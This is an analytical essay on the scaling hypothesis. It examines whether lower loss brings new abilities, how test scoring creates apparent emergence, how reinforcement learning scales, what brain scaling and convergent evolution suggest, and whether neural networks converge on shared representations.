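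Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a model must eventually understand what a text describes to keep lowering its loss. Early in training, loss falls mostly because the model learns letter frequencies, spelling and common word pairs. The remaining errors come where predicting the next word requires knowing, for example, whether a character has died or what happens to ice cream in a freezer.

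Failing to match a name to a pronoun, or to remember that a character has died, barely affects a model's average loss. In one of Gwern's examples, Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that can't match names to pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, even in a sentence written to require the skill. Noticing that a character who was alive ten sentences ago is now dead lowers the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern put the gap between the models of the time and human readers at more than 0.4 bits per character, which leaves room for thousands of improvements that small.

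Gwern compares this to differences between people. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down the stairs, and people differ mainly in rare decisions, where a single mistake can lead to prison or death. A slight improvement in a person's average decision could matter enormously if it affected those rare decisions.

If this is right, a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in ability, and GPT-3 may be an example. Its loss was 1.73 nats, about a quarter lower than GPT-2's loss of about 2.3. Gwern thought the loss had halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 was in bits. Correcting the mistake helps the argument, because the same new abilities came with a smaller drop.

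However, a model could also lower its loss by 0.01 bits by memorising song lyrics and street addresses, and the average loss doesn't show where the improvement came from. Gwern's reasoning establishes which abilities a perfect predictor of text would need, but it is much weaker evidence of what an imperfect one learns first.

Gwern had doubts too, and described the case for pretraining as "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction". Theorists already had algorithms, such as AIXI, that could solve any problem in principle but needed computers larger than the universe. Gwern thought predicting text might be just as impractical. GPT-3's results changed Gwern's mind, but they didn't explain how lower loss leads to new abilities. Gwern didn't know what abilities a further 30 percent drop in loss would bring, and knew of no one else who did.

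### Sudden abilities and how tests count them

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones suddenly did well, even though the loss had fallen smoothly as models grew. They called these abilities emergent, and many people took them as a sign that nobody could predict what the next model would do.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score a test. As *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises it, accuracy can jump between scales while the probability a model gives the right choice improves more predictably.

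Suppose a test asks for the product of two large numbers. The answer has ten digits, the model writes one digit per token, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. If errors on different digits are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per digit raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.6 percent |
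| 70 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 80 percent | 10.7 percent |
| 90 percent | 34.9 percent |
| 99 percent | 90.4 percent |

If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points of accuracy per digit, the models improve steadily from 50 to 90 percent. But on a test of 100 questions with ten-digit answers, the models at 50 and 60 percent would probably get none or one right, and the model at 90 percent would get about 35. A chart of their scores would look flat and then rise steeply.

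The jump still matters to anyone who needs the exact product, since an answer with only nine correct digits is no use to them. But nothing sudden has to happen inside the network, and a researcher who scored each digit separately could have predicted the rise.

The average loss covers every token of ordinary text, so we can't tell from it when a model will start to get the digits right in multiplication problems. Some jumps in ability also remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". The quanta theory of Michaud and colleagues would allow for such jumps.

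### Predicting test scores from loss

Lourie and colleagues reanalysed 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether each task's score followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, fitted well. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear line, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

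The 39 percent covers only the tasks on which models improved predictably enough for a researcher to extrapolate safely. Models also improved on some of the other 28 tasks.

Larger models do worse on some tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites several studies of this inverse scaling, and one in which performance fell at first and then recovered. Better prediction can plausibly hurt performance. If a user asks for a well-known proverb with its last word changed, a model that knows the proverb well may be more likely to end it with the usual word. A still larger model might learn to follow the instruction, so performance would recover.

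Part of the irregularity arises because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better than the RedPajama models at the same loss. On CoQA, a question-answering test, switching the loss measurement from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

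The details of a test also matter. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the study by Gadre and colleagues but improved steadily in another group's experiments, which gave models more answers to choose from.

Loss predicts abilities much better when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design, training settings or tokenizer. There may be exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in how well they did on tasks. Training after pretraining can also change scores, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

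This result is the best evidence that loss measures ability, but it also makes the training text a large part of the explanation. If models trained on different text can have the same loss but different abilities, then loss alone doesn't determine ability. The abilities OpenAI matched to each loss level may therefore not appear at the same loss in another company's models, or in OpenAI's own later models if it changes the training text.

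Researchers at Apple are more optimistic about forecasting. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute. In 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, they fitted this law to each of twelve tests:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and C is the training compute. With A and α fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the formula predicted the accuracy of runs of up to 6.7 times that size with an average error of 2 percentage points. The error was largest, at 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

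The law works partly because −log Q behaves much like a loss. In the ten-digit example, where Q is the test score, −log Q is exactly ten times the negative logarithm of the accuracy per digit. If one of these logarithms follows a power law, so does the other, while Q itself traces an S-shaped curve.

But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The law can predict how an ability will grow once a model shows some of it, but these tests don't show that it can predict when an ability will first appear, because that prediction would have to rely on the excluded low scores. All the runs also used one of two fixed mixtures of text, so the results fit the view that scores are predictable when the data stays the same.

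### The same curve without the abilities

A power law may also be unable, even in principle, to explain ability. Maloney and colleagues derived the curve from the spectrum of the data, which depends only on how strongly pairs of measurements vary together. Any data with that spectrum should therefore produce much the same curve, whether or not it has deeper structure.

In nearly all photographs, detail gets weaker as it gets finer, following a power law. A programmer can generate random noise with the same property, which looks something like clouds. A model trained to fill in missing pixels in this noise should also improve along a power law as it grows, but it would learn only how smoothly the brightness varies and nothing about faces or trees.

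The small transformers trained on random walks are close to a real example. Their loss also followed a power law, although they could learn only how likely each point was to follow another.

A model trained on human text learns far more than that, so the explanation has to involve something in text that the spectrum leaves out. One candidate is how phrases combine into sentences and sentences into arguments. On this view, the spectrum explains how fast the error falls, and this structure explains what a model can do as a result.

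Because of this, the shape of the curve can't show that intelligence is growing. Gwern's argument is unaffected, since it depends on what people write about and would work just as well if the loss fell along some other curve. The level of the loss on real text is also informative, because a model that knew only how pairs of words vary together would eventually stop improving, and a model whose loss fell below that level must have learned something more. There is still no theory of what a model has learned by the time it reaches a given loss.

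### Learning from reward

Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which doesn't aim to lower the loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies how this training scales, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time.

Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They kept back another 1,000 problems, had the model try each one 16 times at regular intervals, and recorded the share of correct answers. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

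R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share correct after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting share and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for ScaleRL, the best recipe in the study. At that value, a model would make 10 percent of its total gain by the time compute reaches a third of C_mid, 90 percent by three times C_mid and 99 percent by ten times. Nearly all the gain comes within a hundredfold range of compute. In pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss.

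A curve for the share of correct answers can't rise above 100 percent, but these curves levelled off well below that, and at different heights. ScaleRL's ceiling was 61 percent. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. The software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them had computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and the extra precision reduced the mismatch.

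Using larger batches of problems and allowing longer reasoning also raised the performance the model could eventually reach, although both slowed early progress. A recipe that does better with little compute can therefore do worse with more. Model size also mattered, since a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

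These ceilings count against the claim that design matters little. Supporters of that claim can point out that once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best design choices, undoing any one of them barely changed the ceiling and mostly affected efficiency. They also trained the model on the same problems repeatedly, so fresh problems might have raised the ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to correctly predict performance over the next 50,000. But this only doubled the compute, whereas Chinchilla was trained with nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest experiment that informed its design.

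The middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight, so this curve may be compatible with the straight lines against the logarithm of training time that Amodei described to Patel in February 2026. Those lines have no ceiling, though, and Anthropic saw them on many kinds of task besides mathematics contests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both shapes to two training runs, and the fits were often hard to tell apart. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

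Anthropic's straight lines could be the middle of curves that later level off. Amodei is probably right that scores rise regularly with compute, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for pretraining, where researchers have tracked the loss over a far wider range.

Google DeepMind found that how predictably agents improve at games also depends on the measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score didn't rise smoothly enough to extrapolate, so they ranked the agents with Elo ratings, as in chess, based on which agent scored higher on each of many levels.

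The ratings rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with a lead of that size beats the weaker agent on roughly 80 percent of levels. The law made accurate predictions at up to 100 times the compute used to fit it. Ratings are the more predictable measure, but they are less informative because they only compare agents with one another and don't measure what any of them can do.

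Zheng and colleagues don't expect every game to have a scaling law. In Craftax, the best network size didn't rise steadily with the compute budget. They link this to a known problem where learning one part of a task interferes with learning another. An agent's own behaviour determines what it sees next, so its training data changes as it improves, whereas a language model trains on text that already exists.

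### What more reward and more thinking cost

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before they answer, which lets developers use more compute on each question. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to compare the returns from longer training with those from longer reasoning.

On AIME, a mathematics contest, giving o1 about 100 times as much compute per answer raised its score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score by only half as much, so the same gain would take about 10,000 times the training compute. A chart covering both o1 and o3 supported this estimate, since scores rose from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

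Ord then compared reinforcement learning and longer reasoning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggested that matching such a step through longer reasoning takes about 1,000 times the compute per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer reasoning, matching the step would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

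Ord thinks the early gains were cheap only because companies started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total training cost by only about 9 percent. But once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive overall. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning before cheap growth ended.

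The million is a rough figure that combines a few charts with an estimate from other kinds of model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The cost of reaching a given level of ability by thinking for longer also falls quickly. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, a few months before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply again.

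The exchange rate between training and thinking can't hold everywhere either. If it did, a model with no reinforcement learning could match a reasoning model just by writing 100 times as much. Ord observes that the first round of reinforcement learning enabled models to use much longer reasoning productively, about 30 times longer in one example. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning can also let models solve tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before.

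### New abilities or better use of old ones

Pretraining explains more of a model's abilities if reinforcement learning draws out existing ones than if it creates new ones. Researchers test this by letting a model try each problem many times. If the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it already had some way of solving it, and further training may only have made the model use that method more often.

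Cheng and colleagues found this pattern most often in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the model was more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but it solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts than the original model. It seemed to have concentrated on methods that usually worked and lost some that were occasionally necessary. On 240 questions, the average number of different methods in a sample of answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

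On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the results were the opposite. Success on the first attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 percent. Across the 240 questions, 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have produced those methods in a larger sample, so this doesn't prove they were new.

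Chess allows closer control because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then taught the models to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and rewarded them for solving puzzles.

On easy puzzles, the rewards mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, they sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but they also reinforced wrong moves. The larger models learned to solve more puzzles on the first attempt, but not many more within 16 attempts.

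The most important result for the scaling hypothesis is that a model's loss before reinforcement learning predicted how well it would play after a given amount of that training. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. So loss may predict how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning even though, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't measure the effects of that training.

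This supports Pachocki's view that later training harnesses an intelligence that comes from prediction. The support is limited, because all the chess models learned from the same kind of games. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning also changed with the budget, rising from 5 to 32 percent for the model with 20 million parameters. Prediction alone therefore became a less efficient way to improve that model.

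### An extension or a different hypothesis

Amodei accepts that what developers scale can change. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) quotes him as writing that now and then "a new type of scaling is added to the training process". His 2017 version of the hypothesis already allowed for this. Gwern's strong version covered tasks as well as data, and Gwern's evidence included game-playing agents that learned each level separately when trained on hundreds of levels, but began to cope with unseen levels when trained on thousands.

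Read as a forecast that more training compute will bring more ability, the hypothesis extends naturally to reinforcement learning. It fits longer reasoning less well, because a model's parameters don't change when it spends more time on an answer. Ord argues that longer reasoning gives the model more time to solve the problem but doesn't make it more intelligent.

Reinforcement learning changes the scaling hypothesis's explanation of improvement more than its forecast. Gwern argues that a model has to become intelligent to remove the last fractions of a bit of error in predicting text. Reinforcement learning doesn't create that pressure. The model improves at whatever earns a reward, so its abilities depend on which tasks developers can build and check, and on how far those skills carry over to other work.

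The fastest gains have come on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on the three measures where progress sped up, all of which rely heavily on mathematics or programming. Amodei told Patel that he already saw substantial carry-over to tasks that are hard to check, but he had a little doubt about whether it would fully extend to work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

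Public experiments have had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every other task.

Amodei could fairly answer that narrow training has this effect, as GPT-1 showed. Testing his claim would require an experiment like the one with game levels. Researchers would keep the amount of reinforcement learning fixed, increase the number of kinds of task, and test the models on kinds they had never practised.

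## Brains, convergent evolution and networks that come to resemble one another

All the evidence so far comes from networks that engineers built. If animal brains also improve mainly by getting larger, the scaling hypothesis describes learning systems in general and not just one family of computer programs. Its supporters point to the size of the human brain, to designs that have evolved repeatedly, and to the long evolutionary history behind a child's ability to learn to talk. More recently, researchers have compared artificial networks with one another to see whether they grow more alike as they improve.

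### A larger primate brain

Gwern's remark that human brains resemble scaled-up primate brains fits the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Researchers used to estimate neuron numbers by counting cells in thin slices of tissue, which is unreliable because cell density varies widely across the brain. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent instead dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension and counted the cell nuclei in small samples. In 2009 Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used this method to count about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex.

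Neuron counts from other species show that brains scale differently in rodents and primates. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much, because the neurons get bigger as well as more numerous. Among primates, it weighs only about 11 times as much. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

The human brain closely follows the scaling rules for primates. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, its mass and its volumes of grey and white matter are what would be expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. The share of its neurons in the cortex is also normal, and some other primates have a larger share. Only the total number of neurons stands out, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts it at about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans. *Brain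 scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy keeps other apes' brains from growing further, and that human ancestors got around this limit.

This supports the idea that a fixed design can become much more capable when it gets larger. But the rules relate the number of neurons to the brain's mass, not to ability. They are more like a table of how much memory each size of network takes up than a scaling law for loss.

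The primate rule is also a product of evolution. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, found that the rules for non-neuronal cells are similar in groups of mammals that separated about 95 million years ago, while the rules for neurons differ from group to group. Primate brains had a design that could add neurons with relatively little increase in size, and rodent brains did not. This fits Gwern's strong version of the hypothesis, in which an architecture that scales has to come first, but it does not support the view that design hardly matters.

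Elephants are an awkward case for the idea that more neurons make a brain more intelligent. An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person's. However, nearly 98 percent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. A supporter of scaling can reply that intelligence depends on cortical neurons. That may be true, but then a neuron's location matters as much as the number of neurons, and there is a risk of choosing the cortex because it puts humans first.

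Whales may be an exception even to the cortical version. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues estimated, from cell counts in brain slices, that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure. Kazu and colleagues give some reason to doubt such a high number. They found that hoofed relatives of whales, such as pigs and giraffes, have a highly folded cortex with few neurons. If whales follow the same rule, their cortex should have fewer neurons than ours despite its size. If the higher count is right, either the number of cortical neurons is a poor guide to intelligence or pilot whales are much more intelligent than people have thought.

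Genetic changes specific to humans seem to have affected both the scale and the design of the brain. Two of the best-studied human-specific genes, ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, increase the supply of cells that produce cortical neurons, which is a fairly literal form of scaling. Another, SRGAP2C, makes the connections between neurons denser and slower to mature, which looks more like a change of design. People also have language and inherit the knowledge of earlier generations, so they learn from far better data than gorillas do. Comparing humans with gorillas therefore can't isolate the effect of size, and neither can comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, because size, design and data all changed together.

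### Designs that keep reappearing

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks, listing 14 design traits that different research groups invented at least three times in different areas of application. Attention, normalisation and gating (which controls how much of a signal passes through) each appeared five times, or four times when counting only inventions from different areas with no authors in common. The paper's explanation is that similar computational problems have few workable solutions, whatever a system is made of. If so, any long search may eventually find a simple design that scales.

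*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind making a similar observation about behaviour. His group found that networks learned how to learn regardless of their architecture. He concluded that any system with a memory will do this if reinforcement learning shapes the memory over a series of related tasks.

The list of inventions is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who have never worked together still read each other's papers. "Universal statistical signatures" calculates that convergence per lineage is about 50,000 times as intense in AI as in biology and attributes the difference to directed search, but borrowed ideas could produce the same result. The list also leaves out traits that appeared only once or twice, so it can't show how often independent searches reach different solutions.

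Some resemblances between networks and brains are deliberate. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) traces convolution and pooling, which merges the responses of neighbouring detectors, to the visual cortex. Convolutional networks therefore resemble the visual cortex partly because they were modelled on it. Attention is a better candidate for convergence. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, its design came from an analogy with databases, but Whittington and colleagues later argued that it is mathematically equivalent to a model of brain areas involved in memory and navigation. It remains unclear whether those brain areas work as the model describes.

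Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina. The two are similar in function and overall plan but differ in structure. An octopus's light-sensitive cells face the incoming light, while ours face away from it and leave a blind spot where the nerve fibres pass through the retina. Insects form images with compound eyes, which have a very different structure. All these eyes use related light-sensitive proteins, and some of the same genes guide their development, so their evolution was not fully independent. Optics explains why cameras and eyes need lenses, but nobody has found a comparable law that limits the ways to be intelligent.

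Crows and apes are a closer parallel to networks. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that complex neural circuits probably arose independently in birds and mammals. Crows can count and ravens can plan ahead, although birds lack the layered neocortex of mammals and use a differently arranged region instead. Bird neurons are also very small, with up to 200,000 per milligram of brain tissue according to Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*, compared with a human average of under 60,000. According to AI Impacts, the bird brain is the only living design besides the primate one that has reached similar numbers of neurons.

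Birds and mammals evolved these brain regions only partly independently. *Research in Natural Intelligence*, a forum post that reproduces part of the Quanta article, describes stretches of DNA that mice, chickens and humans share and that influence how the regions develop. Inhibitory neurons are also much the same in birds and mammals. The two groups seem to have evolved different arrangements of partly inherited components.

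Octopuses are a more distant comparison, since their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. They have around 500 million neurons, most in their arms. *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, a post on a personal blog, argues that people can understand and predict what crows and octopuses do, which would be surprising if intelligence could take endless forms. It describes ChatGPT as similarly familiar. But ChatGPT learned from human writing, and people may be better at noticing intelligence that resembles their own.

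Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately, which suggests that the structure of the eye matters and is not very hard to find. Crows and apes arrived at similar abilities with differently structured brains. This suggests that structure matters less, which is closer to the scaling hypothesis. But crows and apes are successes chosen from a very large number of lineages. They show that more than one design can work, but they are little evidence of how many designs would fail however large they became.

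### A trillion words or a childhood

Human learning poses a more direct problem for the hypothesis, because people need so little text. A 13-year-old has probably heard and read fewer than 100 million words, the limit set by the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized datasets. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, about 10,000 times that limit. Even a person who read eight hours a day for 60 years, at 250 words a minute, would read only about 2.6 billion words.

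The scaling laws make the gap look even stranger. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, training a network on only 100 million words would add about 2.2 nats per token to its loss, compared with 0.08 for Chinchilla's dataset. Even with unlimited parameters, the network's loss would be about 4 nats, equivalent to choosing among more than 50 equally likely tokens. The true figure would be lower if the network read the text many times, and the calculation extends the law far below the smallest datasets used to fit it. Still, a 13-year-old can follow a conversation, so the law evidently describes a certain kind of network trained in a certain way, not learning in general.

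The version of this objection about quantities of data is Patel's paraphrase, though people often attribute the objection to Sutton. Sutton's complaint is mainly about the kind of data. He told Patel in 2025 that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that nobody shows a squirrel the correct action to copy. He regards language as a thin layer on top of this ability, and thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He also argues that nothing in the standard training procedure makes a network generalise well, and that some networks generalise only because researchers kept adjusting them until they did.

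When Patel raised the point about quantity in February 2026, Amodei answered that a language model starts as random numbers, whereas evolution has already connected the regions of a baby's brain to one another and to the senses. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, and what a model learns from its prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, comparing a model's trillion words with one childhood is unfair because it leaves out the evolution that came before the child. Amodei didn't present this as a full explanation.

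The analogy is reasonable for the starting point, but the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained model. It has about three billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 200 times as much, and the genome also has to specify every other organ. Evolution must therefore pass on mostly a wiring plan and some rules for learning, and the child learns the rest.

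Evolution passes on a design. If children learn quickly because they inherit a good one, Amodei is in effect conceding that design matters a great deal, and adding that a simple network can make up for a worse design with roughly 10,000 times as much text. That approach may work very well for a company with the text and the chips, but it does little to support the claim that clever techniques hardly matter.

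Evolution also had no text to draw on, since writing is only about 5,000 years old. People may have evolved a readiness for language, but they have to learn English spelling and the capital of Mongolia during their lives. A model learns both in pretraining, so much of what it learns from its trillion words has no counterpart in evolution. However, people also learn from sights, sounds and touch, so counting only words understates their data. Sight can't account for the whole gap, because children born blind also learn to talk.

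If the analogy holds and pretraining has done the work of evolution, a finished model should pick up new skills about as quickly as a person does. Amodei thinks this already happens inside a long prompt, where models learn and adapt well from up to a million tokens. Patel asked why companies then still build special practice environments. Amodei's argument about variety explains why these environments might help, but it doesn't explain why a model that learns quickly would need them.

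Whatever a model learns from a prompt also disappears with the prompt. Sutton considers this a basic flaw, because the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what a particular client likes and remember it. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that the two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience. They want to build a network with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

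Researchers could test the prediction by teaching a pretrained model and a group of people a skill new to all of them, such as an invented language, and counting the examples each needed. Without such a measurement, Amodei's reply is hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any case of people learning faster to evolution.

### Do networks grow more alike?

Artificial networks are easier to compare than animals because researchers can read every number inside them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and text are like those shadows, and a large enough network can learn about the world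 that produced them.

A network represents each input as a list of numbers. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the lists may differ in length and their entries have no common order. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network represents similarly. They used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision model found the ten other pictures with the closest representations, and a language model found the ten other captions closest to that picture's caption. The score was the fraction of neighbours that matched, so four matches out of ten gave 0.4. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on average.

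The similarity between language models' representations and those of vision models rose roughly linearly with how well the language models predicted text. The highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap from a perfect score was noise or a real difference. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

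Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect scale to make networks' representations more alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is more likely to be able to form the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size. This third reason is close to Gwern's conjecture about sub-models.

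Huh and colleagues also worked out an idealised case in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. A network that does this as well as possible assigns them a similarity that reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If every picture and every sentence captured an event completely, those frequencies would be the same for both, and so would the learned similarities. The researchers acknowledged that real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and found that longer captions brought image and language models closer together.

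Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later questioned these scores in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They identified two ways larger networks can seem more alike by chance. First, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks of 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 comparisons, which will be high even if the networks have nothing in common. Second, some measures rise with a network's width. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs instead of only the nearest neighbours.

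Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs so that pictures and captions no longer matched, repeating the whole procedure, and counting only the part of a score above the shuffled result. After this correction, CKA largely stopped rising with scale, while the overlap between neighbours kept rising. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and argues that the shared relations extend beyond the immediate neighbourhood.

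Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can remove a real trend. It subtracts the best match that chance alone would produce, and that match grows as representations become richer. For the first LLaMA models, the correction changed a size trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They consider it an open question whether networks are converging overall. They also found that about 88 percent of the wider relations that vision and language models shared were just links between nearest neighbours, which weakens the claim of a broader agreement.

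### Coarse agreement

A sample of 1,024 pictures may contain only two of cars, and almost any competent model will then represent them as neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the pool of possible neighbours to 15 million pairs of pictures and captions. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars in the pool, a car's nearest neighbour might be one seen from the same angle in the vision model, and a caption that mentions the same make in the language model.

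Part of this drop comes from how overlap is measured. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 percent of a thousand pictures but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the larger test depends on much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues raise this objection, and Koepke and colleagues themselves found that the overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. So the fine distinctions are real and repeatable within each kind of model, but they differ between vision and language models.

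Missing details in captions don't fully explain why vision models agree less with language models than with one another. Koepke and colleagues wrote increasingly long captions for a standard set of labelled photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On one measure, which ranks all the similarities, that agreement reached only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models.

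The link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among the newer ones, agreement levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose. On the simpler language tests that Huh and colleagues used, the original trend partly continued. Koepke and colleagues used the same vision models throughout, so agreement might still rise if language and vision models improved together.

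### Shared origins

Networks may also resemble one another because they learn from similar data. Most language models learn from much the same web pages, and photographs and captions on the web cover the same popular subjects. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that if a trained network's structure mainly reflects its data, researchers who study networks may in effect be studying the data. Similarity between networks would then be good evidence that the data have structure that networks can learn, but much weaker evidence of a common route to intelligence.

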